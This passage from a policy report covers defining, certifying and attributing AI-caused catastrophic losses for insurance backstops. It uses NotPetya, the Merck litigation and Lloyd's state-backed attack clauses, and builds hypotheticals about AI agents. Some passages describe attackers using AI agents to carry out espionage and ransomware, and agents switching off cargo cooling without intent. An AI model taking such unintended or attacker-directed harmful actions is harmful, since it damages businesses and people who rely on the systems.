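| F. Bad advice | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |

The technology and harm definitions come closest to covering all six, but both would also cover the shopping-centre fire. Combining approaches, as California does, requires an event to pass every test, which narrows the definition but leaves more real disasters uncovered.

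### Reporting a danger and paying for a loss

Legislators and officials wrote the public definitions to collect information and prevent harm. California's legislature said it intended to create more transparency. The European Commission describes the EU's reporting duty as a way to detect risks early, ensure accountability, act quickly and build public trust. Perset and colleagues want governments to learn from incidents elsewhere.

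Broad wording does little damage in a reporting law, because an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. The penalties are also small. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the same wording decided whether a backstop paid, billions of dollars could depend on how a vague term was read, and insurers would have good reason to litigate every such term.

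The word "foreseeable" would cause particular difficulty. It makes sense in a law that requires developers to look for dangers in advance. In a payment rule, it could exclude a disaster that nobody saw coming, but losses that insurers could not foresee or price are a large part of the case for a backstop. To obtain public money, a developer's insurer would also have to argue that the disaster was foreseeable, and people suing the developer could then use that argument to show carelessness.

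Both states also exclude risks from information that a model gives if much the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion keeps developers focused on dangers that AI adds, but it could cause problems if it also determined reinsurance payments. For example, if a model repeated a dangerous error about medicines from an old website, insurers might lose their reimbursement if somebody found the page. Both states also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so an accident with a military model might not count even if it harmed many businesses.

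The reporting procedures would not produce the evidence that a payment decision needs, either. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they conclude, or know enough to reasonably believe, that an incident has happened. Both require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers may correct their reports later, which suits an early warning but means that the first report cannot settle whether to pay.

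Only frontier developers have to report, but deployers will suffer many of the losses and hold much of the evidence about them. State officials review the reports, but the public cannot obtain them through freedom-of-information requests, so an insurer might have no way to check what a developer had admitted. New York will publish only anonymised and combined information, in annual reports from 2028. Its law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible. A report can therefore prompt an investigation into whether a scheme should pay, but is not enough to settle the question.

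### Excluded as AI, refused as not AI

Insurers and the state may reach opposite conclusions about the same loss. Suppose Congress creates a backstop for AI events certified by an official, and certification cancels exclusions in private policies, as in Australia's terrorism scheme. One morning, order records become corrupted at 20,000 companies. Many of the companies have just installed AI agents, and most people assume the agents are to blame.

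Shareholders of one retailer sue its directors for $30 million, alleging that they introduced the agents carelessly. The retailer has $50 million of directors' and officers' insurance with Berkley's exclusion. Its insurer refuses to pay because the claim involves an "alleged use" of AI. As CSIS points out, a claimant only has to assert that AI was involved, however weakly, for the insurer to invoke the exclusion.

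A year later, investigators trace the fault to conventional database software. The official correctly refuses to certify an AI event under the statute, so the exclusion stays in force. If the directors settle the lawsuit for $20 million in the meantime, they or the retailer must pay the whole amount. If the shareholders had blamed "the computer system" without mentioning AI, the exclusion would not have applied on this ground.

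The two decisions can also differ when everyone agrees that AI caused the loss. In the bad advice case, Verisk's CG 35 08 might remove product liability cover from a company that had built a medicines app on the model, because its customers' injuries arose out of generative AI. An official applying California's list would still refuse certification, because the model did nothing on that list.

There is already much room for such gaps. The Geneva Association compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance, and CSIS reports that cover was available in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited in another nine. The available cover included injury and physical property damage from defective AI, which two of Verisk's three forms now let insurers remove.

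Using one definition for both insurers' exclusions and state certification would help, but insurers and certifiers could still read the same words differently. An insurer applies an exclusion to a single claim, often within weeks and based on what the claimant alleges, while a certifier looks at a whole event and may wait for investigators. Britain deals with part of this problem by making a certificate binding on insurers. An AI law could also make a refusal to certify binding, so that an insurer could not treat a loss as AI-related after the state had decided otherwise.

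That rule would protect the retailer. It would do less for the app maker unless the law also prevented insurers from excluding AI losses that fell outside the scheme. Insurers would resist that because those are the losses they are trying to stop covering, and some might withdraw from the market or charge much more. The alternative is to widen the trigger until it matches the exclusions. With wording as broad as Berkley's, the government would then have to pay on the basis of an allegation.

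### Leaving AI out of the definition

A legislature could avoid many of these disputes by not mentioning AI. It might cover any catastrophic digital failure, meaning very large insured losses from software or an online service that stops working, corrupts data or takes harmful actions its operator did not intend. FDD's proposed cyber scheme comes close to this, though it covers only what cyber policies already cover.

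The best argument for the broader definition is that AI often makes no difference to the loss. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, came from conventional software. Suppose two companies release faulty updates on the same day, one to an AI model and the other to payroll software, and each update stops work at 20,000 businesses. Insurers would face the same sudden mass of claims from both and have the same difficulty spreading the cost, but a backstop limited to AI would cover only the businesses hit by the AI update.

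A neutral definition would also last longer. Gale observes that common ideas of AI keep changing because people stop thinking of a task as requiring human intelligence once machines do it routinely. As developers build models into more ordinary software, investigators will find it harder to tell which part failed, and the answer will matter less to the businesses that had to stop work. An official could confirm from system records that a service was down without knowing why a model behaved as it did. Regulators could still use the state reporting laws to learn about AI, so the payment rule would not have to serve that purpose.

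The first objection to a scheme for digital failures is that it would miss disasters in which no digital system fails, including some of the gravest that people fear from AI. The model in the assisted bombing answered its users' questions and kept running, as did the model that gave bad advice. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, its developer might find no fault in the software.

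A neutral scheme would also cost more. Harrington's comparison with computers applies here too, since almost every large business failure now involves software. The public layer could replace cyber cover that private insurers sell today, unless the loss threshold excluded all but the worst events. A neutral scheme would also complicate Trout's proposed bargain with AI developers, which would charge them for each training run in return for covering their disasters. If the same fund paid for payroll software failures, developers could fairly object that they were subsidising other companies' mistakes. The government could spread the cost across all commercial policyholders instead, but developers would then have less financial reason to be careful.

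A neutral statute would not remove the word "AI" from private policies either. Reinsurance covers only losses that insurers cover, so if insurers excluded AI but kept covering other software, the government would reimburse them for the payroll failure but not for the identical failure of the model. The argument about what counts as AI would move to disputes between policyholders and insurers. To prevent this, the law would have to bar AI exclusions for any loss the scheme covered.

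With that condition, the neutral definition seems better for failures that stop systems or corrupt data, because it matches the problem insurers have. It would cover the faulty update, the ransomware campaign if "failure" included deliberate attacks, and probably the runaway agent. Weapons that terrorists build with a model's help need separate wording. California's first behaviour is a reasonable start, once a drafter removes the foreseeability condition and the computing threshold. Neither wording would cover the bad advice, which resembles a defective medicine more than a cyberattack. A legislature might reasonably leave it to product liability insurance, provided insurers had not already excluded it as an AI risk.

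## How much must AI contribute when causes are mixed?

Any law that covers AI losses separately has to specify how much the AI must have contributed. Existing wording differs on this. Verisk excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, the OECD includes harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to, and California requires a frontier model to "materially contribute" to the harm.

Suppose a criminal group uses AI agents to break into a company that sells maintenance software to manufacturers. The supplier has weak security, and the group uses its access to reach 6,000 factories that run a program with a known flaw. The program's maker released a fix a month earlier, but the factories have not installed it. The agents do most of the technical work, while the criminals choose the supplier and set the ransoms. Insurers lose $3 billion. Investigators estimate that without AI the same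 group would have reached only 2,000 factories before defenders shut it out, causing $1 billion of losses.

The attack has at least four causes: the criminals, the AI, the unpatched program and the careless supplier. If a public scheme pays only when AI causes more than $2.5 billion of insured losses, whether it covers the attack depends on how it defines "causes".

### Three ways to count the same loss

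An insurance policy normally pays only if a peril it covers was the "proximate cause" of the loss. *Insurance contract law* (Fletcher and Kramer, 2023) explains that courts in England and Wales look for the cause that was most effective in causing the loss, often called the dominant cause, which need not be the most recent. The University of Exeter, for example, lost a claim for damage from the 2021 controlled detonation of a wartime bomb. The court held that the proximate cause was the dropping of the bomb some 80 years earlier, so the policy's war exclusion applied.

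An official who applied a dominant-cause test to the factory attack would probably name the criminals as the main cause, since they decided to attack and stood to gain from it. None of the $3 billion loss would then count as an AI loss, but all of it would if the official named the AI.

Under a "but for" test, something counts as a cause if the loss would not have happened without it. Insurance law usually requires a cause to pass this test, but passing is not enough, because too many things pass. The factory attack would not have happened without the criminals, and perhaps not without the flaw in the program. A legislature could use the test to calculate an amount of money by subtracting the loss that would have happened anyway from the total loss. Under this added-loss test, the amount is $3 billion minus $1 billion, or $2 billion.

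A material-contribution test asks only whether AI played a significant part. If it did, the whole $3 billion counts.

| Test | What the official must decide | Loss counted | Above $2.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant cause | Was AI the most effective cause? | $0, if the official chooses the criminals | No |
| Added loss | How much more did the attack cost because of AI? | $2 billion | No |
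| Material contribution | Did AI play a significant part? | $3 billion | Yes |

The added-loss test relies on an estimate of the loss from an attack that never took place, here $1 billion, though it seems the fairest test because the public would pay only for harm that AI added. If investigators had put that estimate at $400 million, the added loss would have been $2.6 billion and the scheme would have paid. Insurers would argue for a low estimate and the government for a high one, and neither could prove the other's estimate wrong.

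The statute would also have to specify what "without AI" means. If it means without the particular model the criminals used, the added loss might be zero, because they could have switched to another. If it means a world with no AI at all, investigators would have to remove the defenders' AI too, and the attack might have caused a larger loss. The most useful comparison is probably with an attack by the same group, using no AI, against the same defences.

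The $2 billion is the loss that AI added, not its share of the total. Suppose the attack would have failed without the flaw in the program, and would have cost only $500 million if the supplier had been careful. The added loss is then $3 billion for the criminals, $3 billion for the flaw, $2.5 billion for the supplier and $2 billion for the AI. These figures add up to $10.5 billion, although the attack cost $3 billion. Each figure is correct, but they overlap because much of the loss required several causes at once. If one public scheme measured AI losses this way and another measured losses from careless suppliers, insurers could recover twice for the same factory.

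Paying out the $2 billion would also be awkward. English courts will divide a loss when different causes produced separate parts of it, and the insurer then pays for the parts it covers. In this case, the investigators may know that AI tripled the number of victims without knowing which 4,000 factories would otherwise have escaped. The government could treat two-thirds of every claim as an AI loss, but no insurer could show that this share was right for its own customers.

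### When one cause is covered and another excluded

Before anyone applies the public test, insurers apply the causal tests in their own policies. Suppose the factories' policies cover cyberattacks but exclude losses caused by AI, and a court finds that the criminals and the AI were about equally effective causes. Under the English rule associated with *Wayne Tank* (1974), the exclusion generally overrides the cover. The insurers would then owe nothing, so no insured loss would count towards the trigger.

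The result changes if the policies don't mention AI. In *The Miss Jay Jay*, a 1987 case, a badly designed yacht was damaged in rough seas. The policy covered damage from the seas and did not exclude damage from bad design, so the insurer had to pay. By the same reasoning, a cyber policy with no AI exclusion would cover the factory attack in full.

Courts outside England are split on whether to follow *Wayne Tank*. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to do so in 2001, because Canadian courts read exclusions narrowly and it saw no compelling reason to favour the exclusion. New Zealand's Court of Appeal considered the Canadian decision in 2017 but kept to the English approach. The insurance law scholar Song argues in *Revisiting Concurrent Causation and Principles in English Insurance Law* that English lawyers have made too much of *Wayne Tank*. Lord Denning had already found a single dominant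 cause and discussed two equal causes only "for the sake of argument". Song wants courts to focus on what each contract means. Song's reading of the cases is reasonable, but this focus would make the total insured loss after an AI disaster harder to predict.

Insurers can avoid relying on the courts' rule by using an anti-concurrent-cause clause, which excludes any loss to which a named peril contributed, whatever else contributed and in whatever order. A recent English ruling shows how broadly similar wording can exclude losses. The owner of the Nord Stream gas pipelines claimed about €580 million after explosions in 2022, arguing that saboteurs had caused the damage and that the war in Ukraine was only background. The policies excluded damage "directly or indirectly" resulting from war. CPB Law's *Reinsurance Round-Up* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the claim without having to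 decide who had carried out the sabotage.

An AI exclusion worded that way might remove all $3 billion of the factory losses from cover, even if the agents had contributed much less. It would still have some limit, because even an indirect cause must stand out as a contributing factor, according to an English judgment that Fletcher and Kramer cite.

In a public trigger, the wording "directly or indirectly caused by AI" would let most of the loss count towards the $2.5 billion, but in a private policy's exclusion it would leave the factories without cover. A legislature that used broad wording in the trigger would therefore need to override AI exclusions for certified events, as Australia does for terrorism exclusions.

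### Twenty people and a bus

The tests so far depend on comparing AI with a few other causes, but a disaster may have thousands of causes, none of which made a difference by itself. The UK Supreme Court dealt with that problem in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a test case about businesses that lost income during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Some of the policies covered business interruption resulting from a notifiable disease within a set distance of the premises, typically 25 miles. The government had restricted businesses nationwide because of cases throughout the country. The insurers argued that the restrictions would have come even if nobody within 25 miles of a shop had fallen ill, so the local cases had not caused the shop's loss. They also argued that the cases outside that area, taken together, far outweighed those inside it.

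The court rejected both arguments. It held that every case up to the date of a restriction was an equally effective cause of that restriction, so a business needed to show only one case within its circle. To explain why a "but for" test can fail, the judges imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the fall. The court also considered it unworkable to weigh the insured cases against the uninsured ones.

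An AI disaster could resemble the bus example. Suppose 10,000 companies each run an AI agent built on the same model, and one morning all the agents send payment requests at once. The payment network crashes, though 7,000 agents would have been enough. No single agent was necessary or sufficient to cause the crash. On the court's reasoning, each agent would still be a cause, even if its company showed that the network would have crashed without it.

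The ruling is less help with the factory attack because a criminal's decision, an AI agent and an uninstalled fix contributed in different ways, whereas every case of Covid-19 contributed to the restrictions in the same way. The judges recognised a similar limit when they discussed clauses that cover closed premises. Cover for a loss with several causes depended on the causes being of "approximately equal efficacy". A travel agency whose customers could not enter its shop might have no claim if the real reason for its loss was that nobody could travel. In a later ruling, the High Court similarly refused to treat the earliest Covid-19 cases as equal causes of restrictions imposed long afterwards.

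That limit matters because a trigger that any AI contribution could satisfy, however small, would be far too generous. If one of the criminals had used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note, $3 billion of losses could qualify. The court was also interpreting contracts based on what businesses and insurers would have understood by them, not deciding what taxpayers should pay for. Its rulings do not bind American courts.

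The judgment does show how the added-loss test can go wrong. In an earlier case, hurricanes had damaged a New Orleans hotel and devastated the city around it. The insurer argued that the devastation of the city would have kept guests away even if the hotel had been unharmed, and an English court accepted this in 2010. The UK Supreme Court overruled that decision. The same hurricanes had damaged both the hotel and the city, so the insurer could not rely on the damage to the city to avoid paying for the hotel's lost business.

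AI agents might lock a factory's computers while other agents in the same campaign shut down its only steel supplier. Either attack alone would have stopped production. If officials assessed each attack separately and subtracted the loss that would have happened anyway, they would attribute no loss to either. A statute should therefore compare the actual loss with what would have happened without any of the AI's work in the campaign.

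The ruling may also help insurers refuse claims. English courts had seldom found more than one proximate cause, so insurers had few chances to argue that an excluded cause should override a covered one. The law firm Fenchurch Law warns policyholders that courts may now find several causes more often. A company whose policy has an AI exclusion would have particular reason to worry, since AI could be among the causes of many of its losses.

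### What investigators can measure

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of AI's part in a single attack. In September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that attackers were using its coding tool to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations around the world. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

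That figure measures the AI's share of the work, not its share of the loss. Applied to the $3 billion loss in the factory attack, it would give $2.4 billion at 80 percent, below the trigger, and $2.7 billion at 90 percent, above it. People's work in the espionage campaign included choosing the targets, without which there would have been no campaign. Some of the AI's work was useless, because it sometimes invented login details or reported finding secrets that were already public.

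Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) comes closer to the added-loss test. It defines "uplift" as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Anthropic assesses uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth. These are easier to observe than the cost of a hypothetical attack without AI, but they do not give a dollar loss. In most of the cyber operations the report describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how most attackers use AI.

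Researchers can describe AI's role without measuring how much it contributed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matches attackers' uses of AI to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. A certifier could use such a catalogue to record what the AI did, but not to determine how much of the damage would have happened without AI.

IBM (2026) reported that one in four malicious data breaches was AI-enabled, and that AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The difference is about 17 percent of the cost of an AI-enabled breach. Applying that share to the factory attack would attribute only about $500 million to AI, a quarter of the investigators' estimate.

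IBM's comparison cannot support that calculation. Attackers may use AI against larger companies, whose breaches would have cost more anyway. An average cost per breach also leaves out the number of breaches. In the factory attack, AI tripled the number of victims while the average loss stayed at $500,000, so comparing averages would put AI's contribution at zero.

Surveys of ransomware victims give much higher figures for AI use than IBM's one in four, but they need not conflict with it because IBM's figure covers malicious breaches in general. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* described an October 2026 survey in which 84 percent of victims reported that criminals had used AI. In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65 percent of victims confirmed that AI had made the attack more effective. However, victims mostly see the results of an attack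 rather than the tools behind it, and a skilled person may have written a convincing email without AI. The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that AI is common in ransomware, but weak evidence of how much it adds to the cost.

An official applying the added-loss test today would therefore depend on expert judgement and on records that only the AI's developer might hold. A developer can see how attackers used its own models but not how they used other developers' models. If the attackers ran a model on their own computers, there might be no outside record.

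### When nearly every attack involves AI

A causal test is useful only if some losses fail it, and fewer may fail each year. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* that the security company CrowdStrike found AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year. IBM's figure of one in four was up 56 percent from the year before.

Under a material-contribution test, almost every large cyberattack would eventually qualify. The government would then be running a general cyber backstop, but insurers would still have to prove each time that AI was involved. They would usually succeed, so requiring proof would add cost and delay while changing few outcomes.

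The added-loss test would have a different problem. Investigators can estimate what a group would have done without AI while they still remember similar groups that worked without it. Once all attackers use AI, investigators would have no basis for the estimate. It would be like estimating how much a modern bank would earn without computers. The estimate would also depend on how many people the criminals could have hired instead.

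*Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that research published around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 found AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing familiar methods. For now, AI-assisted attacks therefore seem similar enough to older ones to be compared with them. This also weakens the case for treating them as a separate peril, because insurers already know the methods and mainly face more attacks at once.

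The other causes in the factory attack may soon involve AI too. The program's maker might have used a model to write the faulty code, and the supplier might have relied on an AI agent to watch for intruders. An insurer could then argue that AI had caused the attack in two ways, even if the criminals had used no AI. A trigger that counts AI anywhere in the chain would cover most software failures, but one that counts only the attackers' AI would leave out a disaster that began with a model's bad code.

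### Presumptions, lists and dropping the test

A legislature could respond with a legal presumption. Once insurers showed that an AI system carried out a substantial part of an attack, the law would treat AI as the cause of the whole loss unless the government proved otherwise. Insurers would then have to prove only what the AI did, which investigators can often establish more easily than what would have happened without it. The presumption would also speed up payment.

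The effect of the presumption would depend on how it was drafted. If the government could rebut it for part of the loss by showing that $1 billion would have happened anyway, the factory attack would again count as $2 billion, below the trigger. If the government had to show that AI made no significant difference, all $3 billion would count. Private insurers should not be able to use the presumption. Under ordinary English rules, an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and a presumption meant to release public money could make it easier for insurers to refuse their own customers' claims.

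A statute could list qualifying roles for AI, so that officials would determine what the AI did instead of how much it mattered. The list might include an AI agent entering victims' systems without a person directing each step, or an AI system's own failure stopping a service. The factory attack would qualify under the first role, but the chatbot that corrected a ransom note would not. Officials could check for these roles in system records, without having to imagine how an attack would have gone without AI.

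But the list would soon be out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic presented work by attackers as the first documented case of its kind. By September 2026, it reported that such work had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A role that seemed exceptional when legislators chose it could be part of ordinary crime by the time anyone made a claim. An agency could revise the list, provided that changes applied only to later events, so that insurers knew what they were covered for when they set prices. Like California's list of behaviours, the list might also leave out attacks in which criminals approved each step themselves.

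The simplest reply is to drop the causal test and adopt the neutral definition of a catastrophic digital failure, including deliberate attacks. All $3 billion of the factory losses would then count, and nobody would need the $1 billion estimate. Someone would still have to establish that the attack caused the losses, but insurers already do that when they pay claims.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests several triggers for AI catastrophe bonds, including one that pays when "AI-attributed losses" across the industry pass a set level. This trigger would avoid disputes about which company was responsible, but somebody would still have to decide which losses to attribute to AI. Depending on that decision, the factory attack could add nothing, $2 billion or $3 billion to the total.

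For cyberattacks and digital failures, dropping the test seems the best of these choices. The extra cost of covering attacks without AI should shrink as AI spreads. A higher trigger could limit that cost, and legislators can set one without predicting how criminals will use AI. If they want a scheme for AI alone, counting the whole loss whenever AI played a listed role would be easier to apply than an added-loss test. Estimates of added loss would still help the government study the risk and decide what to charge AI developers, because an error in those uses would not determine whether billions of dollars were paid out.

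If a law covers weapons that terrorists build with an AI model's help, officials have to decide how much help is enough. They may never learn whether the terrorists could have succeeded without the model. If the model's records survive, officials could more easily establish that it gave expert help with a step the terrorists had to complete, and that the terrorists used that help. A statute could make that the test and count the whole loss when it is met.

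## Must the certifier know whose AI it was, or who attacked?

An official may be sure that AI caused a disaster without knowing whose AI it was. Suppose AI agents manage refrigerated containers for 30 shipping lines, and one night they switch off the cooling on 40,000 of them. The food and medicine inside, worth an average of $50,000 per container, spoil. Cargo insurers owe the owners $2 billion.

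A software company built the agents from three models. One developer's model plans the work, and another developer's model checks each command. The model that sends the commands is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, and the software company has modified it. Investigators have four separate questions to answer:

- **Which model was involved?** The planning model may have given a bad instruction, the command model may have misread a good one, or the checking model may have missed the mistake.
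- **Who deployed it?** The software company assembled the agents, but the shipping lines put them to work.
- **Who directed it?** An employee may have ordered the shutdown, an intruder may have fed the agents false instructions, or nobody may have intended it.
- **Who is legally liable?** A court might hold the software company liable for leaving the agents open to an intruder whom nobody ever identifies.

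### What each kind of trigger requires

A cargo insurer owes its customer for spoiled goods regardless of whose model switched off the cooling, unless an exclusion applies. A public layer above property insurance could work the same way. If the law covered any catastrophic digital failure, the certifier would have to establish only that a digital system did something its operators did not intend and that the losses were large enough. If the law covered only AI, the certifier would also have to establish that an AI system sent the commands, but not which one.

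Drafters would make certification harder if they adopted California's computing threshold, because the certifier would then have to identify the model. If they excluded attacks by states, as Pool Re's treaty does, somebody would have to find out who directed the attack.

Cover for developers' liability requires much more evidence of whose AI was involved, because the insurer generally owes nothing for damages until a court finds the developer liable or the parties settle. Somebody must connect the spoiled goods to a particular developer's model. Identifying the model would matter even more under Trout's strict and exclusive liability, since its developer would owe the whole amount. A statute would have to specify how liability applies when an agent uses three developers' models.

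| Trigger | Which model? | Who deployed it? | Who directed it? | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property losses from any digital failure | No | No | Only that the operator did not intend the harm | No |
| Property losses from AI | Only that it was AI | No | Only that the operator did not intend the harm | No |
| Property losses from terrorism, as under TRIA | No | No | Enough to establish human attackers and a coercive aim | No |
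| Developers' liability | Yes | Often | Often | Yes |

### Tracing a model after a disaster

When customers use a model over the internet, its developer can often match a request to an account. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer has no record of their requests. If the software company kept a copy of its command model, investigators could compare the weights with those of published models and probably find the original. If attackers had run the model and then deleted it, investigators might have only the text or code it produced, which many other models could have written.

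Identifying the original model may not settle who is responsible for a modified version. The software company might have removed safeguards or trained the model on faulty shipping data. A liability scheme would need a rule for when a modified model stops being the original developer's responsibility.

If thieves copied a developer's weights and used them in an attack, investigators might identify the model with certainty but not the attacker. Reinsurance with a property trigger could still pay. A strict liability rule would hold the developer liable for the attack unless the law made an exception. Legislators might refuse to make one, to give developers a stronger reason to protect their weights.

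When an agent uses models from several companies, each company may hold only part of the evidence. Suppose the planning model wrote "reduce power use in port", the command model turned this into a command to switch off the cooling, and the checking model confirmed only that the command was in the right format. Each developer's records might show its own model doing roughly what it was asked. To find the mistake, investigators would have to combine the records, with help from companies that might soon be suing one another. Repeating the request might not reproduce the mistake, because a model can answer the same request differently and a developer may have replaced the version involved.

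The records that would identify the model may not exist. Some business customers arrange for developers not to keep their requests, often to protect confidential data. Deployers may delete logs to save money, and intruders may delete them to avoid detection. If a property trigger required proof of which model was involved, the owner of a spoiled container could go unpaid because a distant software supplier had kept no logs.

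### What developers would report, and when

New York's 72-hour and California's 15-day deadlines for reporting an incident seem fast enough to help a certifier, but they might not apply to the containers. Nobody was injured, no model deceived its developer, and switching off cooling is not clearly on either state's list of behaviours. The laws require only frontier developers to report, so the shipping lines would not have to, and the software company would have to only if it was a frontier developer.

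A required report should help identify the model and what it did. It is less likely to reveal who directed the model, especially if the attackers used false identities or stolen accounts.

Developers' monitoring can sometimes provide that evidence. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign against about 30 organisations in September 2025. In November it announced with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Two months is quick for identifying an attacker, but outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind the conclusion.

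A certifier could reasonably expect to know within days that a service had failed, and perhaps within weeks which model was involved. Identifying the attackers could take months or prove impossible, and establishing liability could take years.

### NotPetya and Merck's claim

Insurers and governments have already had to identify attackers in a dispute worth hundreds of millions of dollars, over the NotPetya malware. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) describes how the attack reached the drug company Merck. By mid-April 2017, intruders had got into the systems of the Ukrainian company that made the accounting software M.E.Doc. They hid "backdoors", or secret means of access, in the software's updates, which Merck's server in Ukraine downloaded automatically.

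On 27 June 2017, NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes, and eventually more than 40,000. The malware encrypted data, left computers unusable and displayed a ransom demand, so it looked like the work of criminals. It spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft.

Governments did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until mid-February 2018, more than seven months after the attack. The White House blamed the Russian military in a statement a few sentences long that gave no evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, its highest level of assessment, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Foreign Office minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. The Australian Government (2018) blamed "Russian state sponsored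 actors", a slightly broader group than the Russian military.

Merck had $1.75 billion of property insurance above a $150 million deductible. The policies covered "all risks" of physical loss or damage, including corrupted data, but excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Merck notified its insurers in July 2017. Insurers first raised the exclusion in March 2018, a month after the governments' statements.

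Merck sued on 2 August 2018, and on 20 August most of the insurers refused to pay. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. Merck disputed this.

The trial court ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021 without deciding who had attacked. It held that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare. Insurers knew that cyberattacks, some of them by states, were becoming more common, but they had not changed the wording to exclude them.

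Eight insurers appealed, with about $699 million in dispute, and lost on 1 May 2023. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action, so it did not cover an attack on a civilian software company and its customers, whether or not a government was responsible. They declined to define which other cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the case (Insurance Journal, *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*, 2024). The remaining insurers settled on 3 January 2024, on the eve of the hearing (Bloomberg Law, *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim*, 2024). The terms are confidential. On 23 January, the court dismissed the appeals without ruling on the war exclusion (New Jersey Supreme Court, *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company*, 2024).

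Merck's dispute with its insurers ended six and a half years after the attack, and identifying the attackers took little of that time. Three governments and the insurers' own consultant had blamed Russia by August 2018. The parties then spent more than five years in a lawsuit whose outcome depended on what "hostile or warlike action" meant. Even a quick and accurate public statement about the attackers would not have settled the claim, because it would have bound neither Merck nor its insurers.

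### How Lloyd's deals with state-backed attacks

While the Merck case was in progress, Lloyd's of London began requiring insurers in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies starting or renewing after 31 March 2023. The exclusion must define its key terms and set out a "robust basis" for attributing an attack to a state (Clifford Chance, 2023). The Lloyd's Market Association published model clauses that meet these requirements, and "B" versions that do not because they leave out attribution.

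The law firm King & Wood Mallesons used one of the original clauses, LMA5564, to illustrate the practical challenges of the new exclusions. Under that 2021 clause, the main evidence of a state's responsibility was a statement by the government of the country where the affected computer was. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible, and would pay nothing. The 2023 revision is less rigid. Both sides must consider reasonable evidence, which may include an official statement, and the insurer must prove that the exclusion applies.

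Lloyd's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) sorts the market's clauses into seven types. Four of them show how much can depend on identifying the attacker. The table applies these four to a company like Merck that suffers losses in the United States from an attack like NotPetya, assuming everyone agrees that Russia was responsible.

| Type of clause | Covered if the attack was part of a war with Ukraine? | Covered if it was not part of a war but seriously impaired Ukraine? |
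|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | No | No |
| Type 2 | No | No |
| Type 3 | No | Yes |
| Type 4 | Yes | Yes |

If criminals had launched the same malware for money, none of these exclusions would apply. Lloyd's has barred Type 4 clauses in policies that start on or after 1 January 2025, though insurers can still sell separate cover for cyberattacks that form part of a conventional war. Lloyd's also bars policies without a compliant clause.

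These rules settle more in advance than Merck's policies did, but they leave the insurer and its customer to agree on who attacked, whether the attack was part of a war and how badly it impaired a state. They also apply only to part of the market. Outside Lloyd's, many exclusions still use the same or nearly the same wording as before the Second World War, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*.

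Public reinsurance with a trigger that ignores the attacker's identity could still pay nothing. If a state-backed group had shut down the containers and the owners' policies excluded state-backed attacks, there would be no insured loss to share. Unless the statute overrode those exclusions, somebody would have to identify the attackers.

### Official findings about the attacker

The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) asked the US Treasury to consider a separate standard for cyberattacks that "does not require the identification of the attackers". Its letter of 8 May repeats an argument its cyber committee first made in January 2021. The Academy warns that identifying attackers can take a long time, and notes that damage can spread to people the attackers never meant to harm. The U.S. Treasury quoted the warning about delay in its June 2026 report.

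The letter overstates the law when it describes TRIA as requiring a public finding that "nongovernmental terrorists" caused the event. The Act has no such condition and excludes only acts committed in the course of a war declared by Congress. The Treasury secretary does not have to name the attackers either. If a group claimed responsibility and demanded a change in US policy, the secretary might establish a coercive aim without knowing who its members were. The Academy's concern applies more strongly to an attack like NotPetya, which came with a misleading ransom demand. The letter does not draft the alternative standard it asks for.

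In *Uncle Sam Re*, Cunningham and Talesh (2022) propose that the government name the attackers and that insurers accept its finding. Bryan Cunningham is a former White House national security lawyer, and Shauhin Talesh is a law professor. They interviewed 60 people who work in or around cyber insurance, then drafted a bill, the Catastrophic Cyberattack Resilience Act.

They argue that private lawsuits are badly suited to identifying attackers. The best evidence is often classified, and a government is unlikely to release it to settle an insurance dispute. Attackers plant false clues, and some criminals also work for states. Unless a law required it, neither side in a lawsuit would accept a government's statement as conclusive.

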